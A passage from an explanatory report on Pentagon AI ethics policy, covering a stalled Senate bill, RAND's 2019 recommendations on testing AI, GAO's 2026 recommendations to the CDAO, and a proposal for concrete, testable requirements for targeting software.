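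LegiScan's *Votes* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill, a referral to the Armed Services Committee and no votes, and no later action had turned up by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. New rules on autonomous weapons are more likely to come through the annual defense bill, but the amendment Senator Mark Kelly added to it concerns Directive 3000.09, not the five principles, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Arms Control Association noted that the committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

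### Recommendations to defense officials

The only advice to the Pentagon found under Kotila's name is the 2023 report's call for closer coordination between the innovation offices and the acquisition system. That advice isn't about AI ethics, and no evidence was found on whether the Pentagon followed it.

RAND's most relevant advice on testing comes from a 2019 study of how ready the Pentagon was to use AI. Kotila is not among its 24 listed authors. Congress and the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center requested the study, for which researchers conducted dozens of interviews. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the results, reports that the testing methods of the time could not ensure that AI systems would perform well and safely, especially where a failure could endanger people.

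They therefore recommended that the Pentagon work with industry and universities to improve the science and practice of testing AI. They wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's operational testing office to lead the effort, and every funded AI project to have a budget for testing. They also wanted better contact between the people who build AI and those who use it. None of the recommendations in their summary is directly about ethics, though a system can't be reliable or traceable without good testing.

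Tarraf and colleagues expected tools like Maven, which help people analyse imagery, to reach large-scale use between 2024 and 2029, and most AI in weapons to reach it after 2029. Maven's role in the 2026 war against Iran fits the first forecast. Research for this report found no public accounting of whether every AI project now has a testing budget. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center closed in 2022. The gaps GAO found in monitoring and in identifying risks suggest the underlying problem remains.

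In October 2026, GAO made two modest recommendations: that the CDAO give the Working Council a charter and that it deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but that doesn't guarantee it will act on them. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. As of September 2025, that recommendation was still open, and the Pentagon had sent no update since the previous year's plan.

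A charter would keep the council meeting, but programme managers still would not know what "traceable" means for a particular product. S. 4697 takes a better approach, which would make the CDAO write concrete, testable requirements for each principle. The Pentagon could do this without waiting for Congress. For targeting software, one requirement might be that the screen shows the date of every image behind a recommendation. Another might be that officers in a realistic exercise catch a set share of planted errors while working at the pace their commander intends to keep.
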